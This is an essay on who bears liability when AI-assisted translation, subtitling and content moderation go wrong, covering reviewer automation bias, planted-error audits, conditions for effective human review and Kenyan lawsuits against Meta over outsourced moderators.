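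The European Commission's published model framework contract for services has long limited a contractor's liability to three times the value of the order, unless the contractor was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. For a €205 order, the cap would be €615. The Commission can also reduce the price in proportion to how serious a failure is and charge for each day of delay. But the contractor is often an agency, and the cap doesn't automatically carry over into its contracts with freelancers. The freelancer who checks the text can therefore work on much harsher terms than the public body gave the agency.

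A post-editor who never opened the source text might be found grossly negligent and lose the protection of a liability cap. The agency would have a good argument that nobody should deliver a translation that way. The post-editor could answer that the agency's fee didn't cover the time to do more. That answer is strongest when the agency knew how long the work took and had seen the draft.

Insurance covers only some of this. Professional indemnity policies commonly exclude liability that a person has accepted by contract beyond what the law would impose anyway, so a freelancer who pays for insurance can still be uninsured for a clause the agency wrote. The generative AI exclusions that insurers introduced in January 2026 may also affect translators whose policies include them.

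A reviewer paid five cents a word to check a machine translation may guarantee the entire text, while the company that supplies the translation engine usually promises much less. Google, for example, requires websites that display its machine translations to carry a notice disclaiming all warranties of accuracy.

When neural machine translation gets a medical or technical text wrong, people who rely on the text can be injured, and it may be unclear whether the client, the agency, the post-editor or the engine's supplier is liable. Free online engines can also leak confidential text. In 2017 the Norwegian broadcaster NRK found that documents people had pasted into Translate.com, including some from the oil company Statoil, had become searchable on the web. A post-editor who pastes a client's contract into a free engine can therefore face a claim for breach of confidentiality even if the translation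 is perfect. Rules against doing so only partly solve the problem, because people who are short of time tend to overlook risks they can't see.

In law firms and companies, secure, specially trained engines have reduced the risk to confidentiality. In *Risiken der außerinstitutionellen (maschinellen) Rechtsübersetzung*, Griebel (2024) links these engines to the spread of machine translation in legal translation outside public institutions, a field that had held back partly over confidentiality. Liability remains a particular concern there. In *How can we manage the risks and liabilities associated with legal translation*, Panezi and O’Shea want legal translation to advance legally and ethically, with the aim of "supporting, not suffocating, the human expert".

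Before any of these clauses apply, somebody has to judge whether a text is suitable for machine translation and how thoroughly to edit it. *Risk management and post-editing competence* offers a model for making that choice and notes that customers or project managers often make it, although post-editors also need the competence to assess the risk. Under Davies's rule, the person who sent a medical leaflet for light post-editing should answer for that choice, and the post-editor for errors that light post-editing ought to catch. A contract with one general warranty makes the post-editor responsible for both.

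### Failures with nobody checking

Several documented failures involved no post-editor who could be blamed. In 2017, for example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian building worker over a Facebook post that said "good morning" in Arabic. Facebook's software had translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and no Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police held the man for a few hours before releasing him, and Facebook apologised.

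In 2023, Andrew Deck reported for Rest of World on an Afghan woman whose asylum claim a US judge had rejected because her written statement did not match her interviews. She had said she went through a particular event alone, but the statement seemed to place other people with her. A translator who later reviewed the papers found that an automated tool had changed "I" to "we".

American immigration rules require translators to certify that their English translations are complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. If somebody certifies a machine's output without reading it, the signature gives the court false assurance and makes the signer the obvious person to blame. In the Afghan case, the applicant bore the known consequence.

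### Crunchyroll and its vendor

On 1 July 2025 a viewer noticed that a character's line in the German subtitles of *Necronomico and the Cosmic Horror Show*, a new anime series on the streaming service Crunchyroll, began with "ChatGPT said". The rest of the episode's subtitles had grammar mistakes and garbled names throughout, according to Nwaenie (2025), in *Crunchyroll Investigates Controversial ChatGPT AI Subtitles, Which Violated Its Agreement With Vendor*. Anyone who knew German would have caught the line on a quick read. Either no German speaker read the subtitles, or the person who did could not change the file or did not bother to.

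Crunchyroll said a third-party vendor had used AI-generated subtitles "in violation of our agreement", as Engadget's *Crunchyroll blames third-party vendor for AI subtitle mess* reports. It promised to investigate. By the next day the reference to ChatGPT was gone from the subtitles, according to Aftermath (2025), but viewers had already spread screenshots of it.

Like King Features in the case of the invented reading list, Crunchyroll pointed to a ban on AI that somebody further down the chain had broken. It named no individual, and it isn't publicly known whether the vendor lost the contract, repaid its fee or dismissed a subtitler. Crunchyroll took most of the public criticism because its customers had paid it for the subtitles. A contractual ban would let it recover money from the vendor, but it would still need to explain why nobody had watched the episode with the German subtitles before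 release.

The vendor's price would help show whether the ban was realistic. The industry has little money to spare. Nikolić, Tonković and Díaz Cintas surveyed 1,966 audiovisual translators across Europe in 2022 and found persistent insecurity and large differences between countries.

### The Wikipedia translators

Wikipedia's volunteer editors discuss sanctions in public, which makes one case unusually easy to follow. The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a non-profit, pays people to translate Wikipedia articles with the help of AI. Editors found invented material in some of the translations, according to 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*. A draft about a French noble family cited a page of a book that doesn't mention the family. Some paragraphs in an article on the French Senate election of 1879 cited sources on unrelated subjects.

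Wikipedia's editors responded with a rule that applies only to OKA's translators. A translator who receives four justified warnings within six months for adding content that the sources don't support is blocked after the next such error. Editors may then delete the translator's work unless someone in good standing takes responsibility for it. They didn't block OKA's project. A blocked translator presumably loses the job as well, while OKA loses one of the roughly 80 translators it has worked with.

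OKA had made many of the decisions that shaped the work. It recruited mostly low-paid contractors in the Global South and told them to paste text into chatbots, which at one time included Elon Musk's Grok. In the same instructions, it told them not to change content unless they had checked that the AI was right. A job advert offered $397 a month for up to 40 hours a week, or about $2.30 an hour for full-time work. The advertised workload was 5 to 20 articles a week, depending on length.

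Jonathan Zimmermann, OKA's founder, told 404 Media that translators are paid by the hour and have no fixed quota. He said some of the problem cases involved unusually high output, which he attributed to "individual enthusiasm and speed rather than institutional pressure". Payment by the word rewards translators for skipping checks, and hourly pay does remove that incentive.

But Zimmermann's own figures fit poorly with the advert. *Ten thousand translated articles*, which he wrote under his Wikipedia name, 7804j, describes an evaluation of 119 AI-assisted translations that took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. At that pace, a full-time translator would finish four or five articles a week, at or below the bottom of the advertised range. The evaluated articles may have been longer than usual. Even so, a newcomer in a precarious job could easily take "5-20 articles" as the pace that OKA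 wanted.

The op-ed also reports that well under 1 per cent of OKA's 10,000 articles were ever flagged for such problems, and that there was no wave of suspensions. The percentage is a minimum because it counts only problems that somebody noticed. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who checked the book citation, found errors in the first few translations on the list during a spot check, a very small sample.

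In the most serious case, according to the op-ed, the translator had added content that wasn't in the original, including a citation to an irrelevant page. If so, the translator deserves a good part of the blame, since nobody had asked for additions and checking one citation is manageable. OKA also bore some of the consequences. It now requires translators to run each draft through a second AI model that compares it with the source, as well as reading every sentence themselves, and the founder accepts that more verification will reduce efficiency. The translators do the extra work, but OKA should pay for it because it pays them by the hour.

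## What a reviewer needs in order to catch errors

OKA's translators now have to read every sentence of a draft themselves. Such rules are based on the assumption that a careful reader will find the mistakes. Psychologists have tested this for decades with medical scans and airport baggage, and since 2025 other researchers have tested it with text and judgements produced by AI. Several of the newer experiments used doctors, who know their subject and earn far more than moderators or post-editors, and they also let many errors through.

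### A shift of 1,000 items

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 AI outputs at 30 seconds each, which takes eight hours and 20 minutes without a break. If 20 of the outputs (2 per cent) are wrong, a reviewer who catches 40 per cent of the errors misses 12, and one who catches 90 per cent misses 2. If each error costs $10, as in the earlier model, the better reviewer prevents $100 more damage per shift. A moderator on $1.20 an hour earns $10 in that time, so an organisation that bore the whole loss could afford several more moderators to reach the higher rate.

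Reviewers also reject correct outputs. Someone who rejects 10 per cent of the 980 correct items makes 98 false rejections alongside the 8 correct ones. A manager who checked these rejections would find that more than nine in ten were mistakes and might tell the reviewer to reject less, which could let through some of the 8 errors as well.

### Why people miss errors

Automation bias can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each scan came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to win the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was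 correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. Few hospitals would buy software that was wrong so often, so the exact figures don't carry over to real products.

Wrong AI advice can be worse for accuracy than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped a great deal but incorrect advice made participants much less accurate than they were without it. According to the same review, people defer to the software more when its output is harder to check. A moderator is therefore most likely to accept a classifier's label on the posts where it is least reliable, such as an ambiguous threat in an unfamiliar dialect.

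Errors are also harder to catch when they are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, summarise the leading explanation, that people who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become less willing to say they have found something. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared 60 people searching for common or rare targets and put most misses down to drifting attention.

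Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine breast screening over nine months. Six radiologists later reread all 100 in a single session, where half the scans showed cancer. The radiologists had missed 30 per cent of the cancers in routine work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session, according to *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

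When an AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, its reviewer is searching for rare targets. If the tendency to miss rare targets when scanning images carries over to reading translations, which is a different task, reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as the AI improves. For example, a reviewer might check 1,000 items in an eight-hour shift while the AI's errors fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000. If the reviewer's miss rate rises from 30 to 45 per cent (both invented rates) because errors are scarcer, the reviewer goes from catching 14 errors and missing 6 to catching 5.5 and missing 4.5. The public sees fewer errors, but the organisation gets less than half as many catches from the same eight hours.

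Time limits restrict what a reviewer can attempt. At an ordinary reading pace, a reviewer with 30 seconds can read about 120 words and has no time left to look up a name. A moderator in Tunisia, quoted in UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens*, said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that staff watched at double or triple speed to keep up.

Chaturvedi and colleagues point out that a database returns nothing when it has no matching record, whereas a language model always returns something, and a reviewer can't tell from its tone whether the answer has any support. Clumsy writing used to prompt readers to check more carefully. It is still uncertain whether fluent text makes people check less, since *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that had tested this directly.

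*For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, explains that omissions are hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. The missing "not" in a machine translation is an error of this kind.

### Experiments with AI output since 2025

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published the best-known summary of the older research in 2024. Across 106 experiments, people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The teams tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how people work with current models. They still show why adding a person doesn't always help, since a reviewer who is worse than the software will overrule some correct answers.

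For a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors 18 messages from patients, each with an AI-written draft reply. According to PCMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, four of the drafts contained errors. The medical reference service Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors. At that rate, a reviewer would catch between five and seven of every 20 errors. Epocrates also reports that between 35 and 45 per cent of the faulty drafts went out unedited. Yet 75 per cent of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Rarity can't be the main explanation for the missed errors, because more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty.

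*EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct ratings. They caught 55 per cent of the largest errors but only 29 per cent of the smallest. Noticing an error also had little effect on whether they revised their own ratings, which they did for 21 per cent of ratings where the AI was wrong and 17 per cent where it was right.

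Better displays have not solved the problem so far. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of AI agents. Participants missed small errors with large consequences when they had to read a long record of the agent's steps. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. In a workplace that penalises missed errors, such a display might leave reviewers worse off, because they would approve work more readily and be wrong about as often.

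Skilled review can work, though. In the trial reported in *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists judged that 6.5 per cent of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant hallucinations. They identified most of the hallucinations, and the cardiologists and the AI together made fewer errors overall. When they asked the AI about a hallucination, it corrected itself. The 6.5 per cent comes from the cardiologists' reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they failed to notice.

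*For the record* cites an even larger effect in notes made by speech-recognition software, where human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6 per cent to 7.8 per cent. Errors in those drafts were so common that a reader would have expected to find one, unlike a moderator or post-editor checking the output of good software.

All of these reviewers were professionals or volunteers in a study. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks. A moderator in the seventh hour of a shift, with a quota to meet, would probably do worse than people who know researchers are watching.

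### Two reviewers with the same override rate

Two invented pipelines show how much a low override rate can hide.

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Items checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| AI errors | 20 | 10 |
| Share of errors the reviewer catches | 40% | 80% |
| Items rejected | 8 | 8 |
| Override rate | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Errors that get through | 12 | 2 |

Pipeline A lets through six times as many errors, and nothing in its override rate shows it.

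Real data have the same ambiguity. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed 141 British general practitioners who use AI to write up consultations. It found that 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all the notes, and 16 per cent a tenth or fewer. The second group may have had better software or simpler patients, or they may have read less carefully. *One note in three* (2026) cites a company's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 per cent of AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4 per cent of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right, the clinicians' figure was low mostly because they missed errors.

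A high override rate doesn't prove that review is good either. The reviewer with 98 false alarms had an override rate above 10 per cent and still missed 12 errors. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading correction rates together with review time, staff training and a close look at individual cases.

### Planting known errors

Planted errors, which work like the gold questions in data labelling, can tell the two pipelines apart. Suppose an organisation mixes 50 of them into each reviewer's work over several weeks. Reviewer A catches about 20 and reviewer B about 40, which gives catch rates of 40 and 80 per cent. Dividing the real errors each reviewer caught by the catch rate then gives an estimate of how many the AI made:

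errors made ≈ errors caught ÷ catch rate

The estimate is 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 for pipeline A and 8 ÷ 0.8 = 10 for pipeline B. It assumes that the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, and that somebody has checked the rejections and removed the false alarms.

A test with too few planted errors can give a misleading result. With only ten, reviewer A would catch six or more about one time in six, and reviewer B would catch six or fewer about one time in eight, so a manager could easily mix them up. With 50, this would almost never happen. The organisation also has to remove every planted error before it reaches a customer.

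Planting errors too densely makes the test overstate how well the reviewer normally does, because people find common targets more easily. If all 50 went into one shift, the reviewer would meet 70 errors in 1,050 items instead of 20 in 1,000. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their cases over nine months.

The distortion can also be useful. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10 per cent of the displays. In one block, the researchers added 50 displays that always had a T and told the students afterwards where it was. With these added, the students found more of the Ts in the regular displays, and false alarms stayed rare. A later experiment suggested that the students improved because targets seemed more common, not because of the feedback alone.

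In another experiment the students searched for a T or an O, and they improved mainly at finding the letter the researchers had planted more often. An agency that planted only spelling mistakes might therefore get post-editors who are better at catching spelling mistakes but no better at spotting a missing "not".

Becker and colleagues describe Threat Image Projection, an airport security system that many countries require. It adds pictures of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners learn immediately that the picture was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a standard must take further training. Vendors that cut moderators' bonuses for low accuracy scores could require further training instead.

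The benefit isn't guaranteed outside the laboratory. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried for missed rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also raised false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each scan. Planted errors, if well designed, are therefore a dependable way to measure reviewers but a less certain way to improve their performance.

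A second reviewer can catch more errors but doubles the wage bill. If each reviewer independently catches 40 per cent of errors, together they catch 64 per cent, so about 7 of the 20 get through instead of 12. But reviewers who share a blind spot will miss the same errors, and experiments have given mixed results on whether a second reader overcomes the problem of rare targets.

### The conditions that researchers and unions propose

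Researchers and unions have drawn up lists of what reviewers need. Gaube and colleagues (2026) group these needs into human, technical and organisational factors, including the overseer's knowledge and the time available. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI that writes and tests software, pairs each condition with something an organisation can measure. UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, based eight protocols on a survey of 206 moderators and interviews with more than 40 workers in six countries. Its alliance of moderators' unions put the protocols to companies including TikTok, Meta, Alphabet and OpenAI, according to the federation's *Global content moderators alliance demands Mental Health Protocols in Tech supply chain* (2025).

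The researchers mostly want to prevent harm from AI, while the unions mostly want to protect moderators' health and pay. Together, their lists cover time, evidence, skill, authority and protection from penalties, but the evidence that reviewers need these things is much stronger for some than for others.

#### Time

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires that reviewers have more time than a competent reviewer needs to check a decision. If they can't have that much time, the organisation should limit in advance what the software may do alone, instead of queuing the decision for human approval.

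The time a reviewer needs depends on the work. In a simulation cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that pace, 1,000 notes would take 75 hours, or nine of the shifts in the example. Researchers who studied 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors found that corrections can also use up the time AI was supposed to save, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

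More time doesn't guarantee better checking. In the rare-target experiments that Kunar and colleagues review, forcing people to respond more slowly did little to reduce misses. These results don't justify short time limits, but an organisation can't fix its review just by changing the limit. Extra time helps only if reviewers can use it, for example to open the source.

The choice of which AI system to buy also determines how much work reviewers get. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76 per cent, the first needed people to review 39.2 per cent of cases and the second 29.6 per cent. In a pipeline of 10,000 cases, choosing the first system would mean 960 more reviews.

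UNI Global Union wants targets to reflect how complex the content is. For the most disturbing material, it wants no targets and a limit on each moderator's exposure of one hour a day and five hours a week. At 30 seconds an item, a moderator could review 120 items in that hour, so reviewing 1,000 a day would take nine moderators. The union bases the limit on practice in the emergency services. The limit might also help moderators concentrate, but the union's survey didn't measure accuracy.

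#### Evidence

A reviewer needs something to check the output against. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend showing reviewers the exact passages that support each claim, pointing out where sources conflict and having reviewers justify important decisions in their own words. Showing the source seems safer than having the AI explain its answer, because *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes make people trust a wrong answer more.

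A list of facts to check may help reviewers catch omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI models as reviewers of medical notes, using pairs of notes that differed by one planted error. When asked for an overall score, the best standard design picked out the note with invented or altered content 94 per cent of the time, but the note with an omission only 63 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Software that first listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note reached 79 per cent on omissions in a smaller test.

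Such a tool can prompt a doctor to check whether the note records an antibiotic allergy, which is far easier than rereading everything. But the version that gave specific warnings caught only about a quarter of the notes with an omission, and it wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the complete notes. The experiment didn't test whether people catch more omissions with a list of warnings, and a reviewer who relied on this list alone would miss most omissions.

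*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. A moderation platform could do this by hiding the classifier's label until the moderator has decided. The method doesn't suit post-editing, because post-editors would have to translate the text from scratch before seeing the machine's translation.

Evidence can also be painful to look at. Some platforms let moderators protect their health by blurring disturbing images, but workers told UNI Global Union that they had to remove the blur to label details precisely, and that their performance scores fell if they didn't. The union wants companies to drop targets that discourage blurring.

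#### Skill

The mammogram experiment gives the best evidence that reviewers need skill. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, although they still failed more than half the time. The cardiology trial also relied on people who could recognise an invented finding. Google's rule that raters couldn't skip subjects they didn't know could leave them checking answers without the knowledge to spot errors.

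Reviewers' skill also fades, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regular practice without the AI and measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch unaided. Darapaneni and colleagues want training to include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. The letter experiments give some support for that, provided the training cases resemble the errors people will meet.

UNI Global Union's protocol on training covers health and safety, not accuracy. In a survey, moderators who said their training was adequate complained of mental health problems half as often as those who didn't. This correlation is a good reason to train people, but it doesn't show that these moderators made better decisions.

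#### Authority to stop the process

Gaube and colleagues say that overseers can intervene only if they understand when action is necessary and can make it happen. They also distinguish between correcting individual outputs as they appear and monitoring results over weeks, then retraining or redesigning the system. A reviewer who rejects the same wrong label on 40 posts corrects those posts but doesn't change the classifier.

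A simple rule could connect the two kinds of work. The reviewer in the example rejects 8 items in a shift, or about one an hour. If rejections are independent, six or more in an hour would happen by chance about once in 2,000 hours. A platform could let any moderator who reaches six in an hour pause the queue until an engineer has checked it. With the right threshold, the pauses would cause little disruption, and moderators would no longer have to correct the errors from a broken update one post at a time.

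This condition rests mostly on reasoning, since none of the experiments gave reviewers the power to halt a system and measured the result. The unions have not asked for that power either. None of UNI Global Union's eight protocols would let moderators overrule or stop the AI, though they would let moderators leave a traumatic queue without penalty and challenge automated decisions about their own pay, promotion or dismissal.

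#### Protection from penalties for overriding

Darapaneni and colleagues' condition is that overriding should not harm the career of a reviewer judged on throughput. Rejecting an output can count against a reviewer even if nobody disapproves. If approving takes 30 seconds and rejecting takes three minutes, because the reviewer has to choose a rule and write a reason, each rejection takes as long as six approvals. Eight rejections would add 20 minutes to a shift already longer than eight hours.

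Moderators interviewed by UNI Global Union described pressure to be both fast and accurate. One in Colombia said that managers tell staff to "increase speed" and "punish us for not meeting the quality standard". Many reported that productivity bonuses made up as much as half their pay. The penalties encourage people to approve content to avoid being slow, but also to reject it to avoid missing errors.

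Kunar and colleagues tested what happens when people believe they are missing too much. They gave 60 untrained volunteers mammograms to search, 4 per cent of which contained a cancer. Some volunteers received false feedback that most people miss 20 per cent of cancers and that they themselves were missing around 40 per cent. This group missed fewer cancers than volunteers who got no feedback, but also raised more false alarms. They had become more willing to say "cancer", but their ability to tell scans with cancer from scans without it did not significantly change.

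If moderators react the same way, a vendor that punishes missed violations will get more wrongful removals, not better judgement. This is an inference, because the experiment used feedback instead of fines and had 20 people in each group. In another experiment by the same team, volunteers who heard more about the medical importance of the task missed fewer cancers, which suggests that bad news isn't the only way to motivate people.

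Rewards for finding rare targets can also help. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when they earned a larger reward for them than for common ones, although how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward. An organisation could apply this by paying reviewers a bonus for each planted error they find, instead of for each item they finish. It would also have to track false alarms, or reviewers would reject more items.

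### Overloaded experts and low-paid reviewers

Most of the reviewers studied in this field are not low-paid, including those in an account from New Zealand. Tate and Yang's *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* reports observations from an industry panel and conversations with organisations, not a survey. It describes staff who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often on subjects they know little about. A senior expert then spends hours correcting it. Drafting used to take about 80 per cent of the effort and reviewing 20 per cent, and Tate and Yang think the proportions have now reversed.

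Some experts cope by letting errors through. Others burn out or resign, and the organisation may replace them with junior staff who approve the AI's work quickly. Reviewers would then catch fewer errors, because the junior staff are more prone to automation bias and the remaining experts are just as overloaded.

These experts have the skill that a rater without medical training lacks, and they presumably earn far more, but they still end up doing nominal review, as do the doctors who sent faulty messages to patients. Review can therefore fail without low pay, and raising a moderator's wage without changing a ten-second limit would probably have little effect on the catch rate. Better pay could help indirectly by keeping experienced people in the job.

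How organisations pay reviewers seems to matter more than how much. Moderators who get a bonus for speed lose income when they check carefully, as do post-editors paid by the word. A well-paid expert on a salary can spend an extra hour on a bad report without losing income, although they will still have other reports to review.

Low pay probably matters more after an error than before it. Tate and Yang describe experts who become exhausted and leave, but don't mention any organisation docking their pay for errors they missed. The moderators UNI Global Union interviewed lose bonuses when they miss a quality standard that changes every month, and some depend on their employer for a work permit. Those moderators would find it hard to argue that the limit was unreasonable, and harder to resign. This fits the idea that low pay makes reviewers in a bad review process easier to penalise, but the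 two sources cover different countries and jobs, and neither compares penalties for the same mistake at different pay levels.

A vendor could test the first half of the question in a month by randomly assigning moderators to their usual terms, higher pay or a longer time limit, and planting the same errors in every queue. If only the longer limit raised the catch rate, low pay would not be the main cause. For the second half, the useful comparison would be within one organisation, as with the two journalists.

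## Whether courts and liability law reach the organisation

In the earlier incentive model, an organisation pays for longer checks and better-trained reviewers only if it bears enough of the loss from errors. Courts can make it bear more of that loss. The longest such effort involving outsourced reviewers is in Kenya, where plaintiffs in four lawsuits have tried to hold Meta responsible for work it paid another company to do. Only one of the lawsuits is about wrong decisions on content, and none is known to have produced a final judgment against Meta.

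### Four lawsuits in Kenya

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi for the vendor Sama. He sued Sama and Meta in May 2022, three months after *TIME* published an investigation of the Nairobi site, according to a timeline by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The lawsuit alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental-health support, union-busting, and violations of privacy and dignity, according to Nothias, a researcher at New York University. A month after he sued, the companies' lawyers asked the court to stop Motaung from talking to the press.

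Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over it because its companies are incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case, partly because it offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue there. Meta replied that it did no business in Kenya. Motaung's lawyers did not get permission to serve the papers abroad until January 2024.

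By then a larger group had sued. In January 2023 Meta decided to close the moderation hub that Sama ran for it, and the work moved to another vendor, Majorel. The petition is in the name of Kiana Monique Arendse and 182 others, though later reports count 185 moderators. They allege unfair dismissal and say Meta told Majorel not to hire them. They also say they earned about $2.20 an hour while moderators in other countries earned $18 to $20 (Muthoni, 2026, *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*).

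Meta again said that it was foreign and had never employed the moderators. In an interim decision in 2023, a judge held that Meta was their "true employer", in part because they reviewed posts in Facebook's software. The court ordered Meta to provide medical and psychiatric care but ordered Sama to keep paying the moderators, according to Business Today's *Kenya-based Data Firm Ordered to Pay Fired Facebook Moderators*. Sama replied that it had stopped moderating content and had no income from that work to pay them with, according to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*.

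Former chief justice Willy Mutunga tried to mediate later that year. The talks failed, and the moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, accused the companies of buying time. DW's *Kenya* reported that the court declined in December 2023 to find Meta in contempt of its orders.

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases, ruling that Kenya's employment court could hear the claims against Meta. It did not decide whether Meta had employed anyone in Nairobi or broken any law. Foxglove, a British campaign group that supports the moderators, complained in *Big win in Kenya!* that Meta had spent 18 months disputing the courts' jurisdiction instead of arguing the merits.

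The claimants expected rulings in both cases on 12 February 2026, but Justice Nduma Nderi postponed them without setting a new date. One claimant, Naftali Wambalo, called the delay "a profound failure of the judicial promise", and the group was considering an appeal to the chief justice to speed up the cases, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). In mid-November, Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (2026) still described the litigation as a test of whether Meta can avoid responsibility for the moderators' welfare because it never formally employed them.

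The lawsuit against Meta about content began in December 2022. Abrham Meareg's father, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, was shot dead outside his home in November 2021, three weeks after the first of several Facebook posts that incited people against him. Meareg, the legal adviser Fisseha Tekle and a Kenyan rights group, the Katiba Institute, allege that Meta's algorithms amplified such posts. They want a restitution fund of about $1.6 billion, and they want Meta to employ enough moderators with the right languages and local knowledge. They have not blamed the moderators who handled posts from the war.

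Meta argued that Facebook's terms of service require such disputes to go to American courts. As Gathimba explains, Kenya's High Court kept the case because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Meta says Sama stopped that work three months later. Hiring reviewers in Nairobi therefore exposed Meta to a suit over posts in another country. A company could try to avoid such suits by putting its reviewers elsewhere, but that would not help against Justice Gakeri's reasoning, which also rests on selling advertising.

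In August 2026 Muthoni reported a fourth case, brought by 30 former Sama workers, some of whom had labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses. They want 100 million shillings each (about $770,000) and want the court to void the non-disclosure agreements they signed. A ruling on those agreements could matter to reviewers generally, since former staff who fear being sued for breach of confidence can't easily publish their audit scores or describe how the vendor used them.

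| Case | Filed | What it is about | Decided so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motaung | May 2022 | One moderator's treatment and alleged union-busting | Kenyan courts can hear it |
| Meareg, Tekle and the Katiba Institute | December 2022 | Hateful posts during the war in Ethiopia | Kenyan courts can hear it |
| Arendse and others | March 2023 | Dismissal, alleged blacklisting, pay and mental health | Kenyan courts can hear it; interim orders only |
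| 30 former Sama workers | 2026 | Labelling of sexual and violent footage, secrecy agreements | No known ruling |

### Sama's liquidation

In a letter to creditors that Perrigo reported in November 2026, Sama attributed its liquidation to lawsuits. The lawsuits are probably not the whole explanation, since Meta had ended a major contract seven months earlier.

The effect on the claimants depends partly on which company is in liquidation. The Kenyan cases name Samasource Kenya EPZ Limited, while the group is based in San Francisco. If the Kenyan company is in liquidation, Kenyan insolvency law applies. In a compulsory liquidation, claimants need the court's permission to continue a lawsuit against the company. According to Chambers' *Insolvency 2025* (2025), a guide for lawyers, creditors can appoint a committee to oversee the liquidator. Moderators with pending claims would have to persuade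 the liquidator to count them as creditors before they could have much say.

A judgment against Sama might also be worth little. Kenyan law gives employees priority for some unpaid wages and redundancy pay, up to 200,000 shillings each, but not for trauma damages. If a court awarded a moderator 5 million shillings, including 200,000 in unpaid wages, and ordinary creditors recovered 5 per cent of what they were owed, the moderator would get the 200,000 plus 240,000 of the rest, less than 9 per cent of the award.

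If the court holds Meta liable for the same loss, the moderator can collect the full sum from Meta, and Meta can try to recover some of it from the liquidator. Whether Meta was an employer has been an open question since 2022, and the answer may now decide whether the moderators are paid at all. Ngugi reports that The Oversight Lab, which complained to Kenya's data protection commissioner about the glasses, has criticised outsourcing for leaving workers to pursue a contractor while another company benefits from their work.

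The liquidation could also put evidence at risk. A vendor holds the contracts, audit scores and disciplinary files that would show whether the client set the targets, and a liquidator's main job is to sell assets and pay debts. The claimants would be wise to ask the court for an order preserving those records.

### Kenya's bill on outsourcing

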